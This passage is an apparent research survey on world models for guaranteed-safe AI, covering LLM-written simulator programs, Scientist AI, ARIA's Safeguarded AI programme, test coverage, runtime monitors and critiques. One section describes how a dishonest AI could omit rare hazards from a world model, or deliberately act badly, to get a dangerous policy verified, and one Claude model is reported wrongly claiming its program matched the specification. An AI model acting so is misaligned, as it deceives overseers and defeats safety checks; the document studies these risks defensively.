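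The main caveat, which Schwoebel and colleagues state plainly, is that their checks don't certify that a program's rules are correct, so their word "verified" means much less than it does in guaranteed-safe AI. The system accepted a program if it ran without crashing and never broke the world's declared invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state. For the triage queue, one invariant could be that the number of waiting patients is never negative. A program in which waiting patients wrongly never get worse would still satisfy it. When a smaller model with 3 billion parameters wrote the programs, the checks accepted all of them, although none followed the rules in every case.

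None of these planners proves anything about the program either. A planner that simulates 1,000 continuations may miss one in which the tank overflows, whereas a verifier has to cover every possible continuation. This is easy for the tank program, which has only a few dozen reachable states. An arbitrary Python program can have infinitely many, so a developer would need to restrict the language or prove that a simpler model is a sound abstraction of the program.

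### Arms, blocks and pixels

Physical systems are harder because nobody hands the language model a rulebook. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, tried six existing methods with three open-weight language models on a simulated arm with two joints. The programs had to predict where the fingertip goes when the joints turn. If both parts of the arm have length L and the joint angles are θ₁ and θ₂, the fingertip is at

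x = L cos θ₁ + L cos(θ₁ + θ₂), y = L sin θ₁ + L sin(θ₁ + θ₂).

Of the 18 programs, 17 loaded, and none of them contained a sine or a cosine. Many moved the fingertip in straight lines, as if it floated freely. A straight line is almost the same as an arc for one small movement, so such a program can fit single steps well, but its predictions drift away from the arm's actual motion over a longer plan.

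Bai and Xiong's own method uses the language model only to write programs, which it is good at. The model writes six programs that differ in structure, for example with and without friction, and leaves the constants open. Numerical fitting then finds the constants from the data, and the system keeps the program that best predicts several steps ahead on held-out trajectories. With the strongest of the three language models, the method found the correct law in every run, with arm lengths within 3% of the true ones.

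Even a model with the correct physics could fail in the same way as in the stuck valve example. In two runs the programs were almost identical, except that only one stopped the elbow from bending beyond 2.77 radians, close to the real limit of 2.79. The recorded movements rarely reached the limit, so leaving it out barely changed the measured error. But without it, the planner chose angles the arm couldn't reach, and its success rate dropped from 100% to 83%.

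The hardest task was pushing a T-shaped block into place. A single request to the language model gave a success rate of 12.8%. The rate rose to 92.3% after further rounds in which the model wrote its own contact physics and debugged it on nine tests. A human-written program reached 96.4%, close to the 96.8% that a planner achieved with the true simulator. The human-written program was still better on this task, but only by 4.1 percentage points, and none of these language models was among the strongest of 2026.

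The programs can also model environments observed through images. Bai and Xiong fitted them to positions that an image-processing stage had read from camera images. The planner then succeeded on 87.6% of attempts across four tasks, compared with 85.8% for the best of three neural world models that work directly on the images. *Mind-Studio* (2026) has a language model write one program for an Atari game and compares the program's images with the real game's, pixel by pixel.

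For richer scenes, *Code World Model* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses a coding agent to write and revise a program that keeps track of the world, and a video model to draw the result. As in the car-braking proof, explicit rules determine what happens and a network determines what it looks like. If a player assassinates a city's ruler and leaves, the program can simulate the struggle for succession while the city is off-screen. The system is an early prototype, and the evidence for it comes mostly from looking at the videos.

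### Knowledge without weights

Nobody told the language model in the arm experiment that arms rotate at their joints or gave it the formula. It had learned trigonometry and mechanics from text, and it used them to write a dozen lines of Python. The code expresses knowledge that had been spread over billions of weights, and no one had to inspect the weights to get it.

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed having a trained network write its world model as code, and also having a second AI work out what the network does. Writing the code has advanced much further, since interpretability researchers have so far turned only small networks into explicit programs. Larger and more capable networks are better at writing the code, but their weights are generally harder to interpret.

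Writing the world model also changes what developers have to prove. If people trust an extracted model because of the network's track record, developers must show that the model is faithful to the network. A written program doesn't need that proof. Developers must still show that it is accurate, and they can test it against data and have experts review it line by line, regardless of where it came from. Engineers likewise use Newton's laws because the laws predict how things move, whether or not they match how Newton thought.

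The drawback of a written program is that the network's track record doesn't carry over to it. Suppose a network has predicted patients' blood sugar correctly for ten years, and a developer asks it to write a program describing how insulin works. That program has no track record. It might predict better than the network, as the programs for the triage queue predicted better than the same model did directly. It might also be a textbook account that leaves out whatever made the network's predictions accurate.

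Comparing the program with the network is still useful, even though no proof depends on it. If the network predicts some patients better than the program does, it is using something the program lacks. If the network predicts a danger that the program rules out, someone should find out why. The comparison is especially useful if the program's author might leave things out on purpose, because an auditor can check every line of a program and may still not notice what is missing.

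### What stays behind

The programs a language model writes don't always use knowledge that is already in its network. One of Bai and Xiong's three models, Qwen3-Coder, never proposed rotating joints for the arm, and the planner succeeded 16% of the time, no better than with a program that predicts no change. The researchers then had the same model write a general list of 24 mechanisms from mechanics and robotics, before showing it any task. Given this list, the model proposed rotating joints in three of its six programs, and success rose to 84%.

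A better question was enough to draw out the knowledge, which is encouraging. But the researchers could tell that something was missing only because they knew how arms work. A poor program for a hospital ward might mean either that the model doesn't know any better or that nobody has asked in the right way.

An agent can also act on knowledge that it never writes into its program. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. Some agents had to maintain a program that simulates the game. Others only had to keep notes in English, though they could still run code. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the agents that only had to keep notes scored 59 and those that had to maintain a program scored 51, on a scale that measures completed levels and how few moves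 they took.

When agents also had to simplify the program regularly and check that it reproduced every recorded screen exactly, the score rose to 66. This combination scored highest in all four main comparisons but used about two to three times as much computation as notes alone. Agents using the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort didn't need the program or the checks. With notes alone, they completed every level of the 25 public games in 41% fewer moves than the human baseline.

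Explicit world models for guaranteed-safe AI therefore probably won't appear as a by-product of making agents more capable. If an agent does its job just as well with notes as with a program, its developer has no commercial reason to pay for the program. Anyone who wants a verifier to have such a program will have to ask for it, and perhaps require it.

Some knowledge, such as how to recognise a face, may be impossible to write as a short program. A language model may also have learned that stress raises blood sugar but not by how much. Bai and Xiong's method can handle this by fitting the numbers to data afterwards.

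The biggest gap in this approach is that a network trained only on patients' records or weather measurements can't write out what it has learned as a Python program. If the network has found a pattern that no textbook contains, a language model won't have learned it either, and the developer has to extract it from the network. A language model could help by proposing programs and fitting them to the network's predictions, but the developer would again have to determine how closely the program matches the network.

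### A distribution over theories

All these methods produce one program or a few. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe AI framework, instead wants an AI that keeps many theories and weighs them against each other. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) calls this Scientist AI and describes it as having no goals of its own in the world and only explaining and predicting.

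Its world model is a probability distribution over causal theories. Each theory breaks the world down into simple mechanisms that link a statement to its direct causes, and it can include causes that nobody has observed. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a theory T after seeing data D:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) P(T).

The first factor on the right measures how well the theory predicted the data, and the second measures how plausible the theory was beforehand. Another component, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories.

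In the water tank example, suppose two theories are equally plausible at first: that the valve never sticks, and that it sticks with probability 0.001 per step. After a log of 500 steps with no stuck valve, the second theory has a probability of 0.61/(1 + 0.61), or about 38%. Under that theory, the always-on policy has a 63% chance of causing an overflow within 1,000 steps, so the average risk over both theories is about 24%. A developer with a single program would probably have chosen the first theory, which fits the log better, and "proved" that the policy is safe. After 5,000 steps with no stuck valve, the average risk would fall to about 0.4%.

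The calculation works only because someone included a theory in which valves stick. In a realistic setting there are far too many theories to list. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one way around this: train a neural network to generate theories piece by piece, so that how often it produces each theory roughly matches that theory's probability. The estimate should improve with more training. They also suggest favouring theories that survive translation into ordinary language and back, so that people can inspect them.

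This approach needs no extraction, because the theories are the network's output. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that the long-term plan is to train both components from scratch. But the network that generates the theories is still a black box. If it hardly ever generates a theory in which a valve sticks, the averaged risk estimate will be too low, and an auditor who reads its theories will find nothing wrong with them.

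*AI and World Models* (2026) suggests building an "Engineer AI" on top of Scientist AI. The Engineer AI would design a device and use the world model to prove it safe enough, and non-AI methods would check the proof. That would bring Bengio's plan very close to the original scheme of a world model, a specification and a verifier.

The plan's most immediate use is a more modest system, a non-agentic AI that watches other models, judges what they do and blocks it if necessary. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal organisation, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. In July 2026 it published a formal safety case for such an AI, as Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported. Two months later, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million to speed up the work (Fortin, *ALL IN 2026*, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (November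 2026) describes the system as still under construction.

A guardrail that estimates how likely an action is to cause harm could be very useful, and it might be ready much sooner than a full set of readable theories. But its estimate would come from a neural network, so it would be weaker evidence than a proof that outsiders can check.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, the largest attempt to put guaranteed-safe AI into practice, chose to have world models written rather than extracted. Its first thesis, published in early 2024 under davidad, set out to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. The programme had three parts: tools for modelling and proof, machine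 learning to produce AI systems that could use them, and applications such as energy grids and supply chains.

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, davidad cancelled the main phase of the machine-learning part of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that each frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that many of the abilities the programme had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. It had become more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen.

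ARIA then also dropped its planned second call for applications that control physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's page, the applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than an open chat interface. ARIA had planned them on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but developers did. davidad became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, became director.

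The second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, followed in May 2026. It moves the £18 million once meant for machine learning into the modelling and proof tools. It also drops the goal of early international agreement about gatekeepers in favour of making society more resilient. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

The tools are meant for large numbers of AI agents that write models, specifications and proofs together. One group of projects is developing a common mathematical language for models that mix software, physics, chance and neural networks. The language should be able to express both ordinary probabilities and uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability. Another group is building a store that accepts a theorem only with a proof that a small, trusted program has checked. A third group focuses on people's role. Ammann argues that as machines take over the proofs, people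 will still have to trust the specification and the assumptions around it, so they need to understand and audit both. The world model is the largest of those assumptions.

Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Cybersecurity is a good practical place to start because AI has made attacks easier and DARPA, the American defence research agency, had already shown that formally verified software in a helicopter could withstand determined attackers.

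Cybersecurity is also the field where a world model is easiest to obtain. *Agentic World Modeling* points out that the rules of digital worlds are explicit, and that a machine can check whether a transition follows them. To prove that a program never leaks a password, a verifier needs the program, the rules of its programming language and some assumptions about the hardware. People wrote all or most of these before anyone thought of a proof, whereas no one has written down the rules for how a hospital ward works.

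For harder fields such as epidemics, ecosystems and the economy, Ammann suggests in the thesis that the goal may have to shift from showing that a model is correct to showing that it is consistent. Showing consistency would help scientists who combine models from many sources. It isn't enough for a safety proof, because a consistent model can still be wrong, like the water-tank model that leaves out the stuck valve.

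The money that the programme redirected had been meant for training AI systems to write models and proofs, not for extraction. davidad dropped that plan because general-purpose AI was getting good at this without help. The pivot is therefore not evidence against extraction, and ARIA also funded Cifuentes's work on recovering world models from an agent's choices. The pivot does support the view that the shortage of skilled authors is ending, which makes writing a world model more attractive wherever the relevant knowledge is already in books, code or a language model's training data.

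The programme doesn't yet show whether AI systems can write an adequate model of a hospital ward or a market. Its first large demonstrations will be in software, and some of its funding for other applications is still unallocated. If the cybersecurity projects succeed, they will show that AI can produce proofs about real systems at a reasonable cost. With a ward, the difficulty comes before the proof, in finding out what happens to the patients.

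## How would an error in the world model be caught?

Most developers would check a world model by comparing its predictions with recorded events and correcting it until the two agree. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Javier Aguilar Martín found that a model can pass this check perfectly and still be wrong where it matters most. The experiments used programs written by language models, but an extracted model could fail in the same way.

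### A perfect score with a rule missing

The main experiment used a small chess-like game on a five-by-five board, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if neither general has been captured after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins instead of the game being a draw. The rule decided only 2.5% of games between players who moved at random, because those games usually ended much sooner. Planners that look ahead reached the 100-move limit in 28% to 43% of their games, depending on the measurement.

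Aguilar Martín gave the language model GPT-5.4-mini a game's rules, except for one that had been added, and recordings of 40 random games, and had it write a program that simulates the game. A program passed if it predicted every recorded move correctly. Nine of 20 programs passed, and in all nine cases the added rule had not decided any of the 40 games. All ten programs whose recordings included a game decided by the rule failed. The remaining program failed because it got the basic game wrong.

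Aguilar Martín measured the effect of the omission alone by using a hand-written simulator that was correct except for the missing rule. The simulator was right about at least 98% of the positions its planner considered. That planner scored 0.404 against a planner with the complete rules, counting a draw as half a win. When both planners had the complete rules, the score was 0.495. The nine programs that GPT-5.4-mini wrote did worse, at 0.345, probably because they had other small faults.

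This doesn't happen in every game. Aguilar Martín checked a tic-tac-toe program in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play. In Connect Four, every trial rule that mattered much to a planner also decided at least 12% of random games, so a test of 40 random games would miss such a rule less than 1% of the time. The chess-like game was an exception, engineered so that skilled play leads to positions that random play rarely reaches. A search for a policy that passes the verifier can also lead to such positions.

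### The cost of an omission and the chance of missing it

Aguilar Martín sums up the problem in a formula:

danger = cost of the omission × (1 − rarity)ᴺ.

Here N is the number of trials, and "rarity" is the probability that one random trial triggers the missing rule, so rarer events have lower values. If the trials are independent, the last factor is exactly the probability that none of them triggers the rule. This probability is 36% for the chess-like game with 40 trials. Omitting the rule lowers the score by 0.091, so the expected loss is about 0.03 per game.

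| Rarity | Chance that 100 trials miss it | Chance that 100,000 trials miss it | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 8% | Almost zero | 119 |
| 0.1% | 90% | Almost zero | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 99.99% | 90% | About 3 million |

In the water tank, each step with a working valve is a trial, and if the model leaves out the stuck valve, the always-on policy has a 63% risk of an overflow. There is a 61% chance that the fault won't appear in a log of 500 steps, so a developer who relied on that log would face about a 38% risk of an overflow. With 5,000 steps, the risk falls to about 0.4%. More data solves the problem for a valve that sticks once in a thousand steps, but a valve that sticks once in a million would require millions of steps.

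### One trial from a competent player

Some world models also contain a belief function, which takes an agent's observations so far and returns the hidden states that fit them. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon to show how badly a test can miss an error in this function.

Each player in Beacon has a hidden type, 0 or 1, and takes eight turns. Each turn has one safe move, which depends on the player's own type, and any other move loses immediately. If both players survive, each guesses the other's type, which a single safe move reveals. A player who guesses right beats one who guesses wrong, and otherwise the game is a draw. Two random players both survive once in 65,536 games on average, while competent players always do.

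Aguilar Martín took a correct belief function and reversed its answer in the final round only. It passed all 8,156 checks in 2,000 random games, because none of those games reached the final round. It lost all 1,200 games against the correct version. But when Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game between competent planners, the test found four errors and rejected the function.

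An engineer could do something similar with the tank by jamming the valve open and watching the result. This would reveal more than a long log of normal operation, but someone has to think of testing the valve first. Beacon's competent planners found the final round by themselves because they had the true rules, which nobody has for the real world. The nearest substitute is to run the policy that passed the verifier and compare the results with the model's predictions. If the model leaves out a danger, the trial could cause the accident, so it should start where a spill would do little harm.

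Aguilar Martín also proves a bound on the remaining errors. Suppose the belief function is finished before anyone draws the test games, and 4,000 of the 8,000 test games come from a competent planner. If the function passes them all, we can be 95% confident that this planner would meet an error in at most 0.075% of its games. Lowering that to one in a million would take about three million games from the planner. The bound covers only the planner in the test, so a different policy needs a new test.

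A test must also cover the part of the model that contains the error. One program modelled a version of tic-tac-toe that hides the centre square from both players, but its author hadn't been told about the hiding. The program predicted every move correctly but gave players the right view of the board only 2% of the time. Similarly, a hospital model could describe every disease correctly but be wrong about which disease a blood test indicates.

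### Examples did not supply the missing rule

Once a test has found an error, a developer might show the language model examples of what it got wrong, but this never worked in Aguilar Martín's experiments. After 54 real examples of the added rule and up to 12 rounds of revision, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version both stalled at 95.9% accuracy without writing the rule. Artificial examples, using positions that couldn't arise in play, reduced the larger model's accuracy to 0.4%. But when the instructions stated the rule, the smaller model wrote it correctly on the first attempt.

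The error messages in the first experiment didn't show the correct values. Aguilar Martín fixed this and repeated the experiment, but all 12 new programs still lacked the rule. Nine were otherwise almost perfect. Aguilar Martín concluded that language models translate the rules they are given into code but don't infer missing ones.

This may already be out of date. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents that completed ARC-AGI-3's public games had to work out the rules themselves, though they could experiment as they played. But a more capable model won't help if a rule had no effect on the data, because programs with and without the rule will fit equally well. Only prior knowledge or a better experiment could then show which program is right.

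Finding an error is useful even before anyone can repair it. Until someone works out the missing rule, the developer can have the verifier assume that anything might happen in the states where the predictions failed.

### When the model's author may be dishonest

Guaranteed-safe AI should work even when nobody trusts the AI systems that help to build it. An untrusted AI can supply proofs and certificates because a trusted system can check them with little effort. Omohundro recommended this arrangement in reply to Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, people can write the checker in a few hundred lines of code.

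A proof checker cannot verify that a world model is right, because that depends on the world. An AI that wanted approval for a dangerous policy could therefore give a valid proof relative to a world model that leaves out the danger, so it would have little reason to attempt a false proof.

The formula for danger is much less reassuring when the world model's author is dishonest, because the author can deliberately omit an event that is rare in the tests but harmful in use. If the author expects 100,000 random trials, it can leave out an event that occurs once in a million trials and have a 90% chance of passing. If it also writes the policy, it can make the policy cause that event. In Beacon, the error was almost impossible to encounter in random play but certain to appear in competent play.

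Developers can draw the tests after the model is finished, so that its author can't fit the model to them. They can also choose the test situations without consulting the model, as Aguilar Martín did in Beacon, so that the model's errors can't bias the tests away from situations that would expose them. Both precautions help only if the tests include situations where the error matters.

Extraction can still produce a wrong model, because the method of Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent is trying to succeed. If the agent deliberately chose badly whenever a goal involved the valve, the theorem wouldn't apply and the extracted model would be wrong. A written program is at least easier to inspect. It can't behave differently during a test unless it contains code for doing so, and an auditor can look for that code.

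### Second models and expert audits

A developer could ask several systems for world models and compare the models. If two models each miss 1% of hazards and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only about one hazard in 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues use this kind of calculation for redundant sensors. But if one in ten of each model's omissions comes from a gap in a textbook that both systems learned from, both will miss about one hazard in a thousand.

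Wang and colleagues warn that shared data can make a world model and the system it evaluates fail together. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, Ben Goldhaber, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper, also expected some shared errors, because AI systems learn from much the same body of human knowledge. Goldhaber hoped that an explicit, auditable world model would make them easier to find.

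In Aguilar Martín's results, Qwen and Claude models made the same error as GPT-5.4, leaving out the added rule in a handful of trials. One Claude model detected the positions that didn't fit and concluded that its program "already matched the specification". Using a second company's model would not have helped, because all the models had received the same incomplete rules.

The models therefore need different sources of information. For the tank, one could come from the manual, another from the logs, and a third from the repair crew's list of faults. The verifier could then require the policy to be safe under all three, so that a hazard counts even if only one model includes it. But every false hazard would count too, and with enough models, every useful policy might fail.

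Ammann suggested in The Cognitive Revolution's interview that different specialists should each check one component of a large model against current knowledge, including whether it represents its uncertainty properly. This is a good way to find a wrong equation. To find a missing hazard, it would be better to start from the accident and work backwards, as engineers do with a fault tree. A tank, for example, can overflow only if water enters when it is full. That requires an open valve, so the engineer asks how the valve could be open and thinks of it sticking before seeing any data. This works well for a tank with three or four parts, but it requires a list of the system's parts, which nobody has for an economy.

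### Watching the world while the AI runs

After deployment, the developer can keep comparing the world model's predictions with what happens. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest disabling the AI when there are signs that the world model is inaccurate. Where switching the AI off would be dangerous, as in a moving car, a backup system has to take over and bring the situation to a safe state.

According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), each monitored condition needs a stated assumption, a signal, a threshold, a response with a deadline, and someone responsible for resolving the problem. In the tank, the water level normally alternates between 45 and 50 cm. Suppose the model predicts this but leaves out the possibility that the valve sticks, and the policy never stops the pump. Within two steps of the valve sticking, the level reaches 55 cm instead of the predicted 45. A monitor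 can prevent the overflow by stopping the pump then or up to nine steps later.

The monitor doesn't need any information about valves, so it can catch an error that nobody thought of. But the first visible sign has to come early enough to prevent an accident. If a stuck valve burst the tank at once, the monitor would detect the error too late.

The model must also make specific predictions. The four-state tank model predicts only that the tank stays in Working, which covers every water level, so a rising level doesn't contradict it. Leaving out detail makes a model easier to verify but can make its errors harder to notice.

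Robot experiments give some support for monitoring. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), a robot had to keep a tomato in a dustpan. It lowered its safety estimate when the world model's predictions turned out wrong, so it could act before the tomato left the pan. A detector for unfamiliar situations responded too weakly when camera images arrived late, probably because the old images looked normal even though the predictions based on them were wrong. Checking the predictions themselves therefore seems better than checking only whether the situation looks unusual.

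Responding to an error also takes time. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes AESOP, in which a fast program flags anomalies and a slower AI model chooses a fallback. A controller keeps the fallback possible while the slower model decides, and the system reached a safe region in every test scenario. Another monitor, Code-as-Monitor, missed failures that involved no visible movement. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends also checking that observations are recent and that the fallback is still feasible.

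*Physical AI* (2026) points out that one fault can defeat both the monitor and the backup. If the AI and the monitor read the same level sensor, and it keeps repeating old readings, neither will detect the rising water. The backup should therefore depend on as little as possible. In their self-driving example, Dalrymple and colleagues give the backup a smaller safety specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. The tank's backup needs to assume only that no water enters when the pump is off, which is true whether or not the valve is stuck. Proving the backup safe this way seems more promising than hoping the main model has no errors, provided the warning comes in time.

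### Is the world too complex?

Tests, audits and monitors can improve a world model only if somebody can first produce a reasonable one. Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that nobody will be able to do this for the most serious AI threats in the near term.

One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the code wouldn't make its landing software fail. Their proof didn't cover whether the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software. Dickson says that no physically deployed system has a formal guarantee of the kind guaranteed-safe AI promises.

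Biology is much harder. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body for years. One of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and the human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need measurements of the body to start from, and mapping a millionth of one brain had produced 1.4 petabytes of data by 2024. Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proofs about the effects of DNA would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

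A commenter under Dickson's essay described a problem that arises even for software, which seems like an easier case because its rules are exact. A program could send a database server on the internet a series of ordinary requests that together trigger an undiscovered flaw. Proving the program harmless might therefore require a world model that includes every undiscovered flaw in every computer the program might reach.

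A conservative world model can treat any unverified server as capable of anything, and the verifier can reject actions whose safety depends on that server. The guarantee then covers the AI's actions, so nobody has to prove that the server has no flaws. But the flaw in the example responds to ordinary requests, so the verifier would have to reject those too, and the AI would be of little use if it couldn't safely contact most of the internet.

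Omohundro proposes redesigning important systems so that people can verify them. This suits a power station's control network, where the owner can replace the software, but it doesn't protect the rest of the internet in the meantime. Omohundro agrees that the transition could be very dangerous. Another commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere.

Omohundro also argues that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events, so a formal model has a firm foundation. Critics in the discussion replied that knowing these laws isn't enough to predict most of those events. One said that somebody who knew only quantum field theory would need experiments to work out how water freezes under pressure. A defender of Omohundro's view thought that an unlimited computer could calculate water's freezing point from the known laws, but probably agreed with the critic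 about formal verification. A developer with a real computer has to choose which details to leave out, which is difficult even when the fundamental laws are known.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models. Omohundro cited predictions that AI would reach PhD level at proving theorems by 2026, and AI systems have since gone well beyond that. This makes proofs much easier to find, but it doesn't establish what a new virus does in the body.

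### How far the replies go

If a world model includes its own uncertainty, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. On The Cognitive Revolution, Goldhaber gave the example of a biology model written from half-remembered school lessons, which would support only a very weak guarantee. Ammann described a toxicity model that is uncertain about everything and so would never approve any substance, including medicines.

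This reply works well for uncertainties people already know about, such as how often a valve sticks. If nobody has considered that the valve might stick, the stated uncertainty will be too small. A general allowance for unknown errors would help only if someone could estimate its size, and the formula for danger shows how easily tests can miss rare errors.

Another reply is to keep the domain narrow. A reader of Dickson's essay objected that nobody needs to simulate a human body to build a DNA synthesiser that refuses to make certain listed pathogens. The reader is right, because a verifier can check each order against the list without any model of disease. But Dickson's objection does apply to a broader proposal that Dalrymple and colleagues also make, which is to reject any sequence that could be used to make a pathogen, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

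Ammann accepts much of the objection, telling The Cognitive Revolution that the framework isn't suited to verifying a chatbot. Ammann would start with code, power grids and nuclear plants, and Goldhaber hopes that verification can then spread to other areas as AI makes modelling easier. Even a narrow system interacts with people and other machines, so its model needs extra uncertainty about those interactions. The approach is therefore credible for protecting particular systems, but it gives no guarantee about a general-purpose AI that can act outside them.

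Narrow domains also help with another of Dickson's objections, that a proof may describe a different machine from the one actually in use. A small device that erases its keys when somebody tampers with it is easier to inspect than a data centre, where checking every wire may be impractical. Users of a chatbot on a remote server would still have to trust whoever inspected the server.

The most general reply is that every safety method makes assumptions about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car may drive a million miles safely and then become less safe because people start driving more aggressively around such cars. The assumption that other drivers won't change would stay hidden if the car were only tested, but it would be explicit in a world model, where outsiders could challenge it.

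That is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that the stated assumptions are true or that a proof needs fewer of them. A proof requires somebody to describe everything relevant in advance, whereas a road test uses real drivers and real weather. Dalrymple and colleagues go further and argue that if no sufficiently accurate world model is possible, then presumably no other method could ensure safety either. This is more plausible if the model can be coarse. A drug trial can show that a medicine rarely damages the liver, and a verifier can use that rate without simulating cells. But no trial has measured a comparable rate for a virus that nobody has encountered.
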